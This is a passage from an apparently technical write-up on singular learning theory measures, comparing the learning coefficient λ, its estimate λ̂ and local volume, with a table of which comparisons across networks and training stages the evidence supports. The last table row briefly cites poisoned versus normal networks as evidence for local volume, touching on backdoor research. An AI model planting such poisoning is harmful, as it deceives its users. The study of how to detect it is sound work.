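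Unlike λ, local volume reflects differences in curvature, and it has a clear unit. Unused weights do not change its true value because the prior over them integrates to 1. It could therefore in principle be used to compare architectures, as long as each has a specified initialization and the tolerance is the same. Scherlis and Belrose compared only networks with the same architecture, and say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

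### Which comparisons the evidence supports

The table lists what each comparison requires and whether its values give an order, a ratio or an actual size.

| Comparison | What to hold fixed | Support | What the values give |
|---|---|---|---|
| True λ of two architectures | Data and the way of counting examples | Free energy formula | Order, ratio and size, but not the constant terms |
| λ̂ of deep linear networks of different sizes | Low threshold and chains long enough to settle | Exact values of λ | Approximate size |
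| λ̂ of one network at different stages or training settings | Data, sampler settings and preferably weight scale | Compression tests and changes in behaviour | Order, with exceptions |
| λ̂ of attention heads in one model | Head size, data and sampler settings | Memorized sequences and removal of heads | Probably order |
| λ̂ of one head on different data | Head and sampler settings | Predictions that suffer when the head is removed | Order of effect on the loss, not of λ |
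| λ̂ or 2λ̂/d of language models of different sizes | No agreed procedure | None | No reliable order |
| Local volume within one architecture | Tolerance, prior and sampling method | Poisoned and normal networks | Order |
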